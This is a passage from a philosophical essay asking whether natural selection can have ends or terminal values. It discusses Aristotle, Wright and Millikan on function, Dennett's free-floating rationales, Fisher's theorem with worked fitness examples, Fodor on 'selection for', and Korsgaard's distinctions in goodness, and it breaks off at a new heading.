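Dewey defined an end as a foreseen consequence that guides deliberation. Natural selection neither foresees nor deliberates, so on his account it has no ends, fixed or revisable, and there is no point in asking whether one of them could be terminal without a mind. Dewey traced the mistake of believing in fixed ends to Aristotle's followers, who thought that an acorn grew as it did because the full-grown oak was its end. Scientists gave up such ends in the seventeenth century, but moral philosophers kept them for human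 conduct. Calling fitness the terminal value of evolution puts a fixed end back into nature, where Dewey thought science had shown that we could do without one.

The view also conflicts with PhilGoetz's claim that love and friendship are merely instrumental to the spread of genes, because that claim requires human values to divide into terminal and instrumental. If he replies that they do not divide because they are all instrumental, he still relies on the distinction and has only moved the terminal values from people to their genes.

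## Whether anything can be for an end without a mind

PhilGoetz can attribute terminal values to people's genes instead of to people only if something without a mind can have an end. "End" is a broader term than "terminal value" and covers whatever a thing is for or aims at. Eyes seem to be for seeing, although nobody wanted eyes before animals had them. If eyes really are for seeing, some ends don't need a mind. That would still leave open whether natural selection has an end too, and whether any end of this kind is terminal.

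### Aristotle on nature and craft

Aristotle argues in *Physics* that nature acts for ends, but he first presents the case against this view. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns back into water. The corn then grows, but the rain doesn't fall for that purpose, any more than it falls to spoil the grain on a threshing floor. Perhaps the front teeth likewise come up sharp and the back ones broad out of necessity, and it is a coincidence that this suits tearing and grinding. Empedocles, an earlier philosopher, had described creatures such as oxen with human faces. On his account, the combinations that happened to work survived and the others died out.

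Aristotle's reply has four steps:

1. Such things happen either by coincidence or for an end.
2. What happens always or usually is not a coincidence.
3. Teeth usually come up in the same useful arrangement.
4. So they come up for an end.

He supports the second step with the weather. Nobody calls frequent rain in winter a coincidence, though we might call it one in high summer. But the example creates a problem for the first step. If winter rain is too regular to be a coincidence, it must fall for an end, which his opponents found absurd.

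Still, Aristotle noticed a real gap in Empedocles' account. The death of the badly made animals explains why we don't see them now, but not why each new calf grows the right teeth. Darwin's theory fills the gap with inheritance, which can make a useful accident regular. So either there is a third possibility besides coincidence and ends, or "for an end" is broad enough to include what selection produces. Several modern philosophers have taken the broader reading of "for an end".

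Aristotle considers the objection that nature cannot have purposes because it doesn't deliberate. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, he says, and plants send their roots down for food. He adds that "art does not deliberate" either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would turn into a ship by nature. His best comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself, because the source of the change is inside the thing that changes.

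Aristotle's remark that art does not deliberate is odd, since shipbuilders do deliberate. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on nature, deliberation, and purposiveness*, explains that it answers the objection that craft and nature cannot be alike because craft involves deliberation. On her reading, the source of the purpose in both cases is something that does not deliberate. She also questions whether Aristotle can explain ordinary intentional actions in the same way, since an action such as leaving a dull party early does not involve practising a craft.

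Aristotle is right that acting for an end does not require deliberation, since a practised writer spells most words without deliberating. But the writer has a mind and wants to write the word, so the example leaves open whether ends can exist without anyone wanting anything.

Aristotle's remarks about mistakes are more useful. He thinks a deformed animal is a failure to reach an end, as when a doctor pours out the wrong dose. Rain cannot fail in this way, because nothing has gone wrong with it when it misses a cornfield.

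### Purpose after Darwin

Biologists still say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs. Many wanted to keep this way of speaking without suggesting that evolution follows a plan, and in 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of living things. Okasha (2022) explains the underlying distinction in *Goal Attributions in Biology*: Darwin's theory gives us reason to reject the idea that the process of evolution is directed at a goal, but the organisms it produces can still be goal-directed.

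The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint at which it stops, and that an evolved program guides it there. A salmon swimming home stops when it reaches the stream where it hatched. Its program existed before it set out, so we don't have to suppose that its future arrival causes the journey. Natural selection has no such endpoint and no program to guide it.

Mayr had in mind a program written in DNA. Okasha doubts that there is one, because a gene's surroundings affect when it is active and what it does. *Evolution and the Purposes of Life*, a New Atlantis essay critical of the standard view, argues that biologists have hardly tried to explain how the program works. Okasha would replace the program with an inner state that represents the goal, consciously or not. An animal might compare this state with its present situation and act to reduce the difference.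 It is less clear that this works for a tadpole growing into a frog, since we would have to say that something in the tadpole's genes represents a frog.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel preferred to look at how a system behaves. A goal-directed system can reach the same state by different routes, and it adjusts when something disturbs it. The New Atlantis describes an example from a 1934 book by the biologist E. S. Russell. A certain flatworm, if turned upside down, rights itself with a spiral twist that starts at the head. Experimenters cut a triangular piece from the middle of one and laid it upside down on a plate. With no head to begin the twist, the piece instead curled one edge underneath, gripped the plate and pulled the rest of itself over.

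But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any starting point, and returns there after a push. Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha thinks that no version of the account has succeeded. Behaviour can also mislead us about what an animal is doing. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it, and they appear to plan the route. Experiments suggest that they only follow a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

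Okasha therefore takes seriously the possibility that goal-directed processes, such as a firefly's display and an immune response, have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something. This would support Searle's view that observers supply nature's purposes. But it would not settle whether observers also supply the functions of hearts and eyes, because a function is not the same as a goal. For example, we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve.

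Even in behaviour, a goal can differ from a function. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed plankton that swim up and down as the daylight changes. They also respond to artificial light, so the goal of the movement is to keep the light steady. Wright thought its function was to keep the oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton follow the light, but their ancestors benefited from something that usually went with it.

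### Wright's analysis of function

In an article called *Functions*, published in 1973, Wright proposed a definition that applies to organs and tools alike. The function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with redirecting the whole debate, and thinks that much later work refines Wright's idea.

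By this definition, pumping blood is a function of the heart. Pumping meets the first condition, since animals have hearts today partly because of what pumping did for their ancestors. It also meets the second, since blood moves because the heart is there.

The sound also results from the heart's being there, but it is not why animals have hearts. If an ancestor's heart had been silent but pumped just as well, its descendants would have done no worse. The sound fails the first condition, so it is not a function, even though it has accompanied the pumping for hundreds of millions of years and doctors find it useful.

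Searle imagines people who value the heart's thumping above everything else. On Wright's definition, their admiration does not give the sound a function. But if they started to breed animals for loud hearts, after some generations the animals would have hearts of that kind because of the noise, and making the noise would then be one of their hearts' functions.

The second condition is also needed. Wright pointed out that oxygen is in our blood because it combines easily with haemoglobin, yet its function there is to help release energy. Combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there, so the definition correctly doesn't count it as a function.

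A light switch also fits the definition. It is on the wall because it turns on the light, and the electrician knew this when she fitted it. The explanation for the switch therefore includes someone's thoughts, while the explanation for the heart includes only births and deaths. If Wright's definition is correct, both explain what something is for, and a mind can give a thing a function but isn't necessary for it to have one.

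He later offered a similar account of behaviour, which Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) quotes and criticises. On this account, a creature does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about, and occurs because it tends to do so. The definition uses the phrase "for the sake of" without assuming that a "sake" is a thing that exists, in a mind or elsewhere.

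### The leaking hose

Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's 1973 definition in *Wright on Functions* (1976). A scientist is working with a hose that carries poisonous gas. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The escape of gas results from the leak, and the leak is still there because it lets gas escape, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. Both conditions hold, so Wright has to say that the function of the leak is to release gas, even though the leak isn't for anything.

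The case also matters for theories other than Wright's. On some theories, a part gets its function by helping to maintain an organised system, and so itself. The leak is relevant to these because it helps to maintain itself by disabling the only person who could mend it. Garson (2017) argues against such theories in *Against Organizational Functions*.

Ruth Millikan's theory avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. Put roughly, a thing has what she calls a proper function if:

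- it is a copy of earlier things,
- those earlier things actually performed the function, partly because of the features it has copied, and
- it exists because they did.

A human heart meets these conditions, because people inherit the genes for it from ancestors whose hearts pumped. The leak does not, because it isn't a copy of any earlier leak. Millikan wrote that her analysis and Wright's do not overlap, and she did not present hers as a correction of his. Her "because" refers to causes in the past. Wright had denied that his "because" could be reduced to what things of the same kind did before, and Millikan complained that he never explained how a present fact could cause something to be there now.

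She also allows that a thing can get its function from whatever produced it. If an inventor builds a can opener on an entirely new principle, it is still for opening cans, even if it never opens any.

Millikan's main argument concerns things that don't work. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it diseased. This is hard to explain if a thing's function is simply what it does or could do. The philosopher Robert Cummins had proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On this account, clouds seem to have the function of making rain, because rain keeps the soil moist, even though a cloud, like Aristotle's rain, cannot be defective. Millikan agrees that clouds function *as* rain-makers, but denies that making rain is what they are for.

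Another way to avoid history is to say that an organ's function is whatever organs of that kind typically contribute to survival and reproduction, which is close to Boorse's own view. Karen Neander raised a well-known objection. If a disease blinded every member of a species, eyes would no longer typically contribute anything, so we could not say that the eyes were failing to perform their function. On Millikan's account we can, because an eye's function depends on what eyes did in earlier generations. Garson has argued that supposedly ahistorical theories of function also need history, and Conley replied to him in *Functions and History* (2025).

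Millikan accepts a strange consequence of her theory. If scattered molecules happened to come together and form an exact double of you, the double's heart would move its blood but wouldn't be *for* moving blood, because the double would have no ancestors. Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people. She adds that this has never happened. In practice, anything so well organised has the right kind of history. Its organisation is therefore a reliable sign that its parts are for something, but isn't what makes them so, just as litmus paper turning red is a reliable sign of acid but isn't what acidity consists of.

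She also applies the theory to minds, arguing that conscious intentions have proper functions too, which match what the person intends. If so, minds would have purposes for the same kind of reason that organs do. This reverses the mind-only view, which holds that organs have purposes only because some mind has them.

The double is a more serious problem here. Suppose it shivers and reaches for a blanket. When someone tells it that the blanket is soaked, it takes a coat instead. By the change-of-belief test, it wanted the blanket as a means to getting warm. On Millikan's theory, its reaching has no purpose, because nothing about it has the right history. She could say that the test is only a sign of wanting, like the litmus paper. But this seems wrong for wants, because if we found out that a friend had come into existence by accident last week, we would have no reason to doubt that she was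 cold.

Millikan's theory may still be right about organs and wrong about people, because a thing's function could depend on its origin even though whether a value is terminal depends on the value's role.

### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett's survival robot got its purposes from the sleeper inside it, but he also held that there are reasons no one has ever thought of. In *The Evolution of Reasons*, Dennett (2014) distinguishes two senses of "why": "how come?", which is about the process that produced something, and "what for?", which is about its purpose. On the early Earth, things had causes but no purposes. Natural selection then produced traits that exist because of the good they did, so we can answer both questions about them. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, and writes that "there were reasons before there were reason representers".

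Some worker honeybees lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, and other workers eat the eggs. Okasha says we can describe the workers that eat them as wanting the queen's offspring to survive instead of other workers' offspring, but that a bee doesn't really want anything.

The reason for the behaviour is nevertheless quite exact. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters who share only a mother. Take a rare gene in one worker. It came from the queen with probability 1/2, and if so, each of the queen's sons also has it with probability 1/2. For a half-sister's son, the gene has to pass through one more parent:

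Chance that the queen's son has the gene = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Chance that a half-sister's son has it = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

A worker who eats a half-sister's egg, making room for one of the queen's, doubles the expected number of copies of her own genes in the egg that is raised. No bee has ever worked this out, and no human had until the twentieth century, but Dennett would say that the reason for eating the egg existed all along.

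A sceptic may think that the word "reason" adds nothing, because we already know which bees left more descendants and calling this a reason doesn't help us predict anything new. Dennett has a partial answer, because we can use the reason to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. If the queen mated only once, her workers would be full sisters with a relatedness of 3/4, and a sister's son would have the gene with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. That is more than the 1/4 for the queen's son, so we would expect less egg-eating. But Hamilton's rule gives the same prediction without mentioning reasons, so the sceptic can reply that the prediction comes entirely from the arithmetic.

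Dennett also thought that we could fully understand natural selection only by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that the supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, because "Mother Nature" simply does what she desires. On the comparison between selection and Bayes' rule, by contrast, selection has something like belief but nothing like desire. Because the two comparisons disagree so completely, it is risky to treat either as evidence that selection literally wants something.

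A more important objection is that a free-floating rationale explains why a trait exists without showing that anyone or anything values the result. The calculations about bees show which behaviour spreads the gene, but not that its spread matters to the bee, the hive or the gene. The same kind of calculation could explain why a virus makes people cough, and the coughing would have a rationale in the same sense.

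Dennett could answer that human valuing developed gradually from reasons of this kind, and that no creature was the first to value things. That may well be true. But a gradual change can still lead to a real difference, and a history that begins with no one valuing anything doesn't show that the earliest stages contained hidden values.

### Does natural selection have a function?

So far the ends belong to hearts, can openers and the behaviour of bees, but PhilGoetz's argument needs more than this. According to Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Dennett bases the reasons of organisms on the purposiveness of natural selection itself. But a thing can get its function from a process that has no function. A heart needs a history of selection to be for pumping, but it doesn't follow that selection was for anything.

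Natural selection does not meet Millikan's conditions for having a function. It would have to be copied from earlier processes of selection because they did something useful, and it was not. Some of the machinery that selection depends on does have a function, such as the enzymes that repair damaged DNA and so affect how often mutations occur. But that function belongs to the enzymes, which have ancestors of their own, rather than to selection.

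Wright's definition is broader, and one could use it to argue that selection has an end, but the same argument would give the leak in the hose an end too. Selection keeps species adapted to their surroundings, which meets the second condition. If it had not done so, life might have died out when conditions changed, and there would be no selection today. On this argument, selection is still here because it keeps species adapted, and that is its function. But the leak has also lasted because of one of its effects.

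The usual definition of natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and doesn't mention ends. A pigeon breeder who wants longer tails and lets only the long-tailed birds mate meets all three requirements, and this process has an end, the one the breeder has in mind. In 2024 the journal *Biology & Philosophy* published a proposal to add a "no teleology" condition to the definition. If such a condition rules out any process that someone or something steers towards an end, the definition excludes the pigeon breeding but still covers selection in the wild.

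However, a new definition can't settle whether fitness is evolution's terminal value. It would make "natural selection has no end" true by definition, and anyone who thought evolution did have an end could just stop calling it natural selection. The answer depends on whether the changes in wild populations meet the condition, and the evidence suggests that they do. Mutations do not become more common because a species is going to need them, and selection has no foresight, as the case of the two mutations showed.

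### Are the ends of organs terminal?

The end we assign to a heart is usually a means to something else. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the muscles, which let the animal catch food, which keeps it alive to breed. All these effects helped hearts to spread. Okasha notes that the choice of which link in such a chain to call *the* function is partly a matter of convention.

Wherever we start, the chain leads to reproduction, and biologists often describe survival and reproduction as an organism's overall goal. Okasha thinks this is a useful way to speak when an animal's traits all serve the same goal, but they don't always. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes infected ants climb a blade of grass each evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat them. The fluke needs to enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climb doesn't help the ant reproduce,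 though its foraging still does.

Reproduction comes last in the chain because it explains why hearts spread, and the explanation needs nothing further. We could call it a terminal end for that reason, but only in the sense that an explanation stops there, as with the chess program that stopped calculating. Reproduction can be terminal in this sense even if nothing pursues it for its own sake.

Okasha describes two tests, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, for whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then condition it to dislike that food. A rat that stops pressing had been doing so to get the food, while one that keeps pressing is acting out of habit. In the second, a different action starts to produce the food, and the experimenters see whether the rat can learn to switch to it. Okasha considers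 the second test too strict a requirement for goal-directed behaviour in general, but Dickinson argues that rats pass both.

These tests are close to the change-of-belief test, applied to an animal that cannot tell us what it wants. A rat that passes them presses the lever as a means, so it must also want something as an end, whether that is the food, its taste or relief from hunger.

A heart would fail both tests. When someone cuts an artery, each beat pushes more blood out of the body, and the heart usually beats faster as the pressure drops. Pumping normally keeps the animal alive, but the heart doesn't pump *in order to* keep it alive, in the sense that the rat presses the lever to get food. The heart's function is a means to other things, but the heart has neither instrumental nor terminal values.

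Selection can adjust hearts over many generations, as it removed the eyes of cave fish. It has a terminal value only if it keeps or drops organs for the sake of reproduction, as the rat presses or ignores the lever for the sake of food. The heart's function cannot support that claim, because the heart would be for pumping whether or not selection had an end.

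## Whether natural selection has one definite goal

If natural selection keeps or drops organs for the sake of reproduction, there should be a fact about what counts as success. "Reproduction" could mean the average number of offspring across a population, the number that each animal leaves, or the spread of one variant at the expense of its rivals. These often rise together, which makes them easy to treat as a single goal. When they diverge, we can see which of them selection increases.

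### When average fitness rises

Suppose a population contains two types in equal numbers, and all offspring are copies of their parent. One type leaves 1.0 offspring per head and the other leaves 1.1, whatever the rest of the population is like. The average, which biologists call mean fitness, is 1.05. In the next generation the fitter type's share is 0.5 × 1.1 ÷ 1.05, or about 52.4 per cent, so mean fitness rises to about 1.0524.

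We could have predicted this gain from how much the types differ. Each type's fitness is 0.05 away from the mean, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the gain:

0.0025 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.0024

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a general result of this kind in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his continuous-time version, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Fisher claimed to have found biology's counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection never lowers mean fitness.

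That would make mean fitness an attractive candidate for selection's goal. In the example, it rises until the fitter type has replaced the other. The variance is then zero and selection stops, as *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) explains for any number of types with constant fitness. The biologist Sewall Wright similarly pictured evolution as a population climbing towards a peak.

Even here, mean fitness is sure to rise only if mutation is very rare, according to the version of the theorem that *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives for separate generations. Suppose the fitter type has taken over completely, and one in a hundred of its offspring then mutates into the other type. Mean fitness falls from 1.1 to 1.099. Someone who thinks that mean fitness is selection's goal can fairly attribute this fall to mutation, since selection tends to raise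 mean fitness.

### When average fitness falls

Selection can also lower mean fitness by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the players are animals that meet at random, and offspring behave as their parent did. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none.

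If a share p of the population cooperates, the averages are:

Cooperator's offspring = 3p

Defector's offspring = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Mean fitness = p × 3p + (1 − p) × (1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

A defector always leaves 1 + p more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors spread whatever the mix.

| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's offspring | Defector's offspring | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
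| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

If a population starts with almost all cooperators, its mean payoff falls from about 3 to about 1. Nothing interferes with selection here, because copying is exact and the payoffs for each kind of meeting never change.

If we halve every payoff, each type's share of the population changes as before, because the change depends only on the ratio between the two types' offspring. But defectors who meet only other defectors now leave half an offspring each, so the population dies out. People sometimes fail to reach their goals too, but it is hard to see why mean fitness, or the survival of the population, should count as the goal of a process that moves away from it in every generation even when nothing obstructs it.

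Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and he constructed an example. Price (1972) argued that the theorem describes only part of the change in mean fitness. Suppose that cooperators and defectors start in equal numbers, and that cooperators leave 1.5 offspring each and defectors 3. Mean fitness is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. After one generation, a third of the population cooperates. If each type still left as many offspring as before, mean fitness would rise by 0.25 to 2.5, and this gain equals the variance divided by the original mean. But with fewer cooperators to meet, cooperators now leave only 1 offspring each and defectors about 2.33, so mean fitness actually falls to about 1.89.

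Price attributed the gain to natural selection and the loss to a change in the environment. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) splits the change in a similar way, with one part for changes in gene frequencies when each gene's average effect on fitness is held constant. On this reading, selection always raises mean fitness, but the environment sometimes lowers it by more.

Birch objects that selection itself often changes the average effects of genes. In the example, selection made cooperators rarer, which is why both types left fewer offspring. If we attribute the gain of 0.25 to selection, we should also attribute the loss of 0.61 to it. Okasha once suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment. Birch replies that if the environment includes other animals' genes, selection in such cases always changes that environment.

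Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves a version of the theorem that holds even when mean fitness falls. On a suitable measure of distance, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the population's make-up changes. More variance therefore means faster change, but not change in any particular direction. The result is also too general to be evidence of a goal. Baez shows that the same equations can describe any set of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their present values. These could include the amounts of water in a row of connected tanks, which nobody thinks has a goal.

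### Success relative to rivals

In both examples, the type that leaves more offspring than average takes a larger share of the next generation. So we can rule out mean fitness as selection's goal, but not relative success. This fits PhilGoetz's claim that terminal values concern the frequencies of gene variants.

However, selection need not move a population toward any particular set of frequencies. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Roughly, orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak matings in the territories of orange ones. Each colour does well when the colour it beats is common, so each colour spreads in turn.

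If the mix of colours eventually returns to exactly where it started, any quantity that depends only on the mix must also return to its starting value, so it cannot have risen at every step. In a population like this, no measure of the mix always increases under selection.

A defender could say that selection's goal at each moment is the spread of whichever type is then fitter, though that goal would change every time a different colour became fitter. In a football league, the better team usually climbs the table, but we don't conclude that the league supports whichever team is currently playing best.

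### Do organisms act as if maximising fitness?

Perhaps the goal belongs to the organisms that selection produces. In a population of defectors, each animal does as well as it can given what the others do, since one that switched to cooperating would leave no offspring instead of one. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Biologists who study behaviour often assume, similarly, that organisms act as if trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Many who study the mathematics of gene frequencies doubt that their theory justifies this assumption.

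The biologist Alan Grafen tried to justify it in a project called Formal Darwinism. He described a population in two ways. One was an equation for how selection changes gene frequencies. The other, which he borrowed from economics, was a list of the options open to an organism and a quantity that the best option would maximise. He then proved four links between them:

- If every organism takes the best option, there are no differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
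- If every organism does equally badly, there are still no differences to act on, but a better option would spread if it appeared.
- If some organisms do better than others, each gene's frequency changes according to how strongly the gene is associated with doing well.
- If there are no differences to act on and no available alternative would spread, every organism is taking the best option.

Grafen's first proofs, in 2002, used each organism's own fitness and excluded social behaviour. In 2006 he extended them to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness instead. He assumes that there is no mutation and that all the organisms face the same problem. He also assumes that an option's value does not depend on how common it is, so the proofs do not cover the cooperators and defectors. Other biologists have suggested treating the current mix of behaviours as part of the environment, but then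 the best option may change from one generation to the next.

Birch accepts the links but denies they show that organisms maximise fitness once a population is stable. His example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none have 0.8 because of malaria, and people with two have 0.2. If people mate at random, the sickle-cell gene settles at 20 per cent of all copies. Only 32 per cent of newborns then have one copy, the fittest combination, but the population is stable because both versions of the gene have an average fitness of 0.84.

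If everyone has one copy, they all have the highest fitness available, so selection has no differences to act on. But a quarter of their children will have no copies and another quarter will have two, so mean fitness will fall from 1 to 0.75 in the next generation. The population therefore doesn't stay in the state where every member does as well as possible, though it can be stable in one where many members do badly.

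A new mutation might one day give protection against malaria without also causing an inherited disease. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. At the final stop, genetic obstacles no longer prevent organisms from doing the best they can. Birch points out that reaching that stop depends on whether the right mutations appear and the environment stays the same for long enough. We can't determine either from theory alone.

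Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that biologists do not need to believe that any trait is perfect. They work out what would be best for an organism so that they can make testable predictions, and to do this they need to know whose goal they are considering. Gardner thinks Fisher's theorem shows that the organism is the agent and that its goal is to maximise its fitness, or its inclusive fitness if it interacts with relatives. Veit (2021) reports in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that Okasha retorted that Gardner was "guilty of reading his own" agenda into Fisher.

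Okasha seems right about the theorem, which relates variance to change and contains no notion of trying. The predictions may still be useful. Gardner also applies the method to genes, cells and some groups. We can view a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as an agent maximising its own inclusive fitness, or as part of the body's response to infection. Gardner accepts both views because they lead to the same predictions. That is sensible for a research tool, but it does not identify one goal for selection.

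In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), according to Wilson's review, Okasha concluded that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness. Biologists who think organisms are well adapted have to support this with evidence.

### Selection for one property rather than another

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more basic doubt about whether selection can favour anything definite. Polar bears are white and match their surroundings. In the Arctic these properties always occur together, so we cannot tell which one selection favoured by counting the bears that survived. A breeder could choose bears for being white rather than for matching the snow because she can think about one property without the other, but natural selection cannot think. Fodor allowed that laws of nature might also determine which property was selected for, but he denied that there are suitable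 laws about which traits succeed.

He made this argument in "Against Darwinism" (2008) and, with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). He thought Darwin had relied too heavily on the comparison with breeders. In a 2008 interview quoted by HuffPost, he said that Darwin never got it clear "that there really isn't a designer".

If Fodor was right, selection could hardly have a definite goal. He doubted that a mindless process could select *for* one of two properties that always occur together. His argument is more radical than the mind-only view, under which evolution still selects for fitness.

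The blog post *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* argues that Fodor confuses what we can say with how the world is. You may know your father without knowing who a masked man is, but the masked man could still be your father. Likewise, selection might favour one property even if we could not tell which. This is a good reply to the claim that we cannot tell, but Fodor's objection was that the theory of natural selection did not itself distinguish the two properties. He agreed that an experiment could separate them, for example by putting white bears in orange surroundings.

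Elliott Sober had already described a possible basis for the distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example is a child's toy that contains balls of several sizes and a series of shelves with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls fall all the way through. The smallest balls are all green, and no others are. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small.

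A ball falls because it is small, whatever its colour. A large ball painted green would stay near the top, and a small one painted red would still reach the bottom. The sorting doesn't depend on the toy having a designer, since gravel shaken over cracked rock sorts itself in the same way. Likewise, hearts were selected because they pump, not because they make noise.

This is a good answer to Fodor's claim that selection for a property needs a mind or a special law. But the toy also shows that a definite criterion is not enough to give something a goal, since nobody would say that the toy values having small balls at the bottom.

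Sober's distinction also does not single out one property when several belong to the same causal chain. White fur makes a bear harder to see, so it can get closer to seals, eat more and therefore raise more cubs. Each of these properties helps cause its reproductive success, so there is selection for all of them.

If fitness is the number of offspring an animal leaves, then selection is for traits such as thick fur and sharp eyesight, not for reproductive success itself. Fitness only measures the result and can't cause it, just as no ball reaches the bottom because it reaches the bottom. Some philosophers instead define fitness as a tendency to leave offspring, which might help cause the result, as a glass may break because it is fragile.

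Fodor's argument may also partly hold where neither of two outcomes can occur without the other. If a population contains only two variants, one variant's share cannot rise unless the other's falls, so no experiment could show that selection favours the rise rather than the fall. But a person can care about one such outcome and not the other. A woman playing chess with her daughter may want to win and still be sorry that her daughter has to lose. A person's values can therefore be more specific than any difference in causes would show.

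### Treating evolution as an agent

In the same 2018 book, Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about evolution in terms of goals. The first is to treat an organism as an agent, as when he describes the egg-eating worker bees as wanting the queen's offspring to survive. The second is to treat natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best variants and discards the rest. Okasha thinks the first is sometimes justified, but he distrusts the second.

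Darwin wrote that natural selection was "daily and hourly scrutinising" variations, and he thought such metaphors were harmless. In the Big Biology interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha says Darwin was too casual about this, because selection has no foresight or goal. Okasha also thinks the metaphor encourages people to treat the simplest kind of selection as typical. In a case like the one with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1, selection looks like someone steadily improving a population. People thinking of that case will not expect selection to replace cooperators with defectors until everyone is worse off.

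Veit thinks the metaphor may help people learn about evolution, though he agrees that it probably does more harm than good. He mentions that Hannah Rubin defended it in 2019.

Okasha treats an organism as an agent only if its traits all serve the same goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. This condition gives another reason to doubt that selection is an agent. Some flowering plants fail it. They grow the parts that normally make pollen, but genes in their mitochondria stop the pollen from forming. Plants inherit these genes only through the female line, so pollen does nothing to spread them. Genes in the cell's nucleus do spread through pollen, and in some species selection has favoured nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

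We cannot easily say whether such a plant is trying to make pollen. It is even harder to say whether selection is trying to make the plant do so, because selection favours both the genes that stop pollen production and the genes that restore it.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that we tolerate much disunity in human agents. A man may want to smoke and want to quit, and we don't conclude that he wants neither. But he can weigh the two wishes and let one override the other, whereas nothing weighs the plant's conflicting genes against each other. How much pollen the plants end up making depends only on how fast each kind of gene spreads.

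## Whether something can be good in itself with no one to value it

A drought seems bad for a flowering plant even if the plant has no single goal, wants nothing, and withers unseen. People who say that value doesn't need a mind may be thinking of cases like this, and may mean only that something can be good or bad without anything valuing it. That is different from claiming that something mindless, such as natural selection, values a result for its own sake. PhilGoetz's argument depends on the claim about valuing, whereas the best-known arguments in ethics and environmental philosophy are about goodness.

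### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that philosophers often confuse two distinctions by treating "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". The first distinction is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from some other source. The second is between final and instrumental goods. It concerns how we value things, and it matches the distinction between terminal and instrumental values.

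We can therefore value something as an end because of its relation to something else. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may treasure the dress without having any use for it. She would refuse to exchange it for a perfect copy, because the dress is special to her only because Diana owned it.

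The table combines the two distinctions. Its first row assumes, as Kant did, that people have worth in themselves.

| | Someone values it as an end | Someone values it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Good in itself | A friend | A person whom a schemer uses |
| Good because of something else | Diana's dress | A train ticket |

To call something a terminal value is to say that it is valued as an end. This leaves open whether it is good in itself or its value depends on something else, and it may have no value at all. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, mentions a tattered teddy bear that has no value, though a child values it for its own sake.

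Langton also corrects Korsgaard, who had treated "instrumental" only as a way of valuing things. Langton objects that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do, so a thing can be good as a means when nobody values it. But penicillin could still have cured somebody. It is harder to say whether anything could be good if there were nobody it could ever help or please.

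### Moore's two worlds

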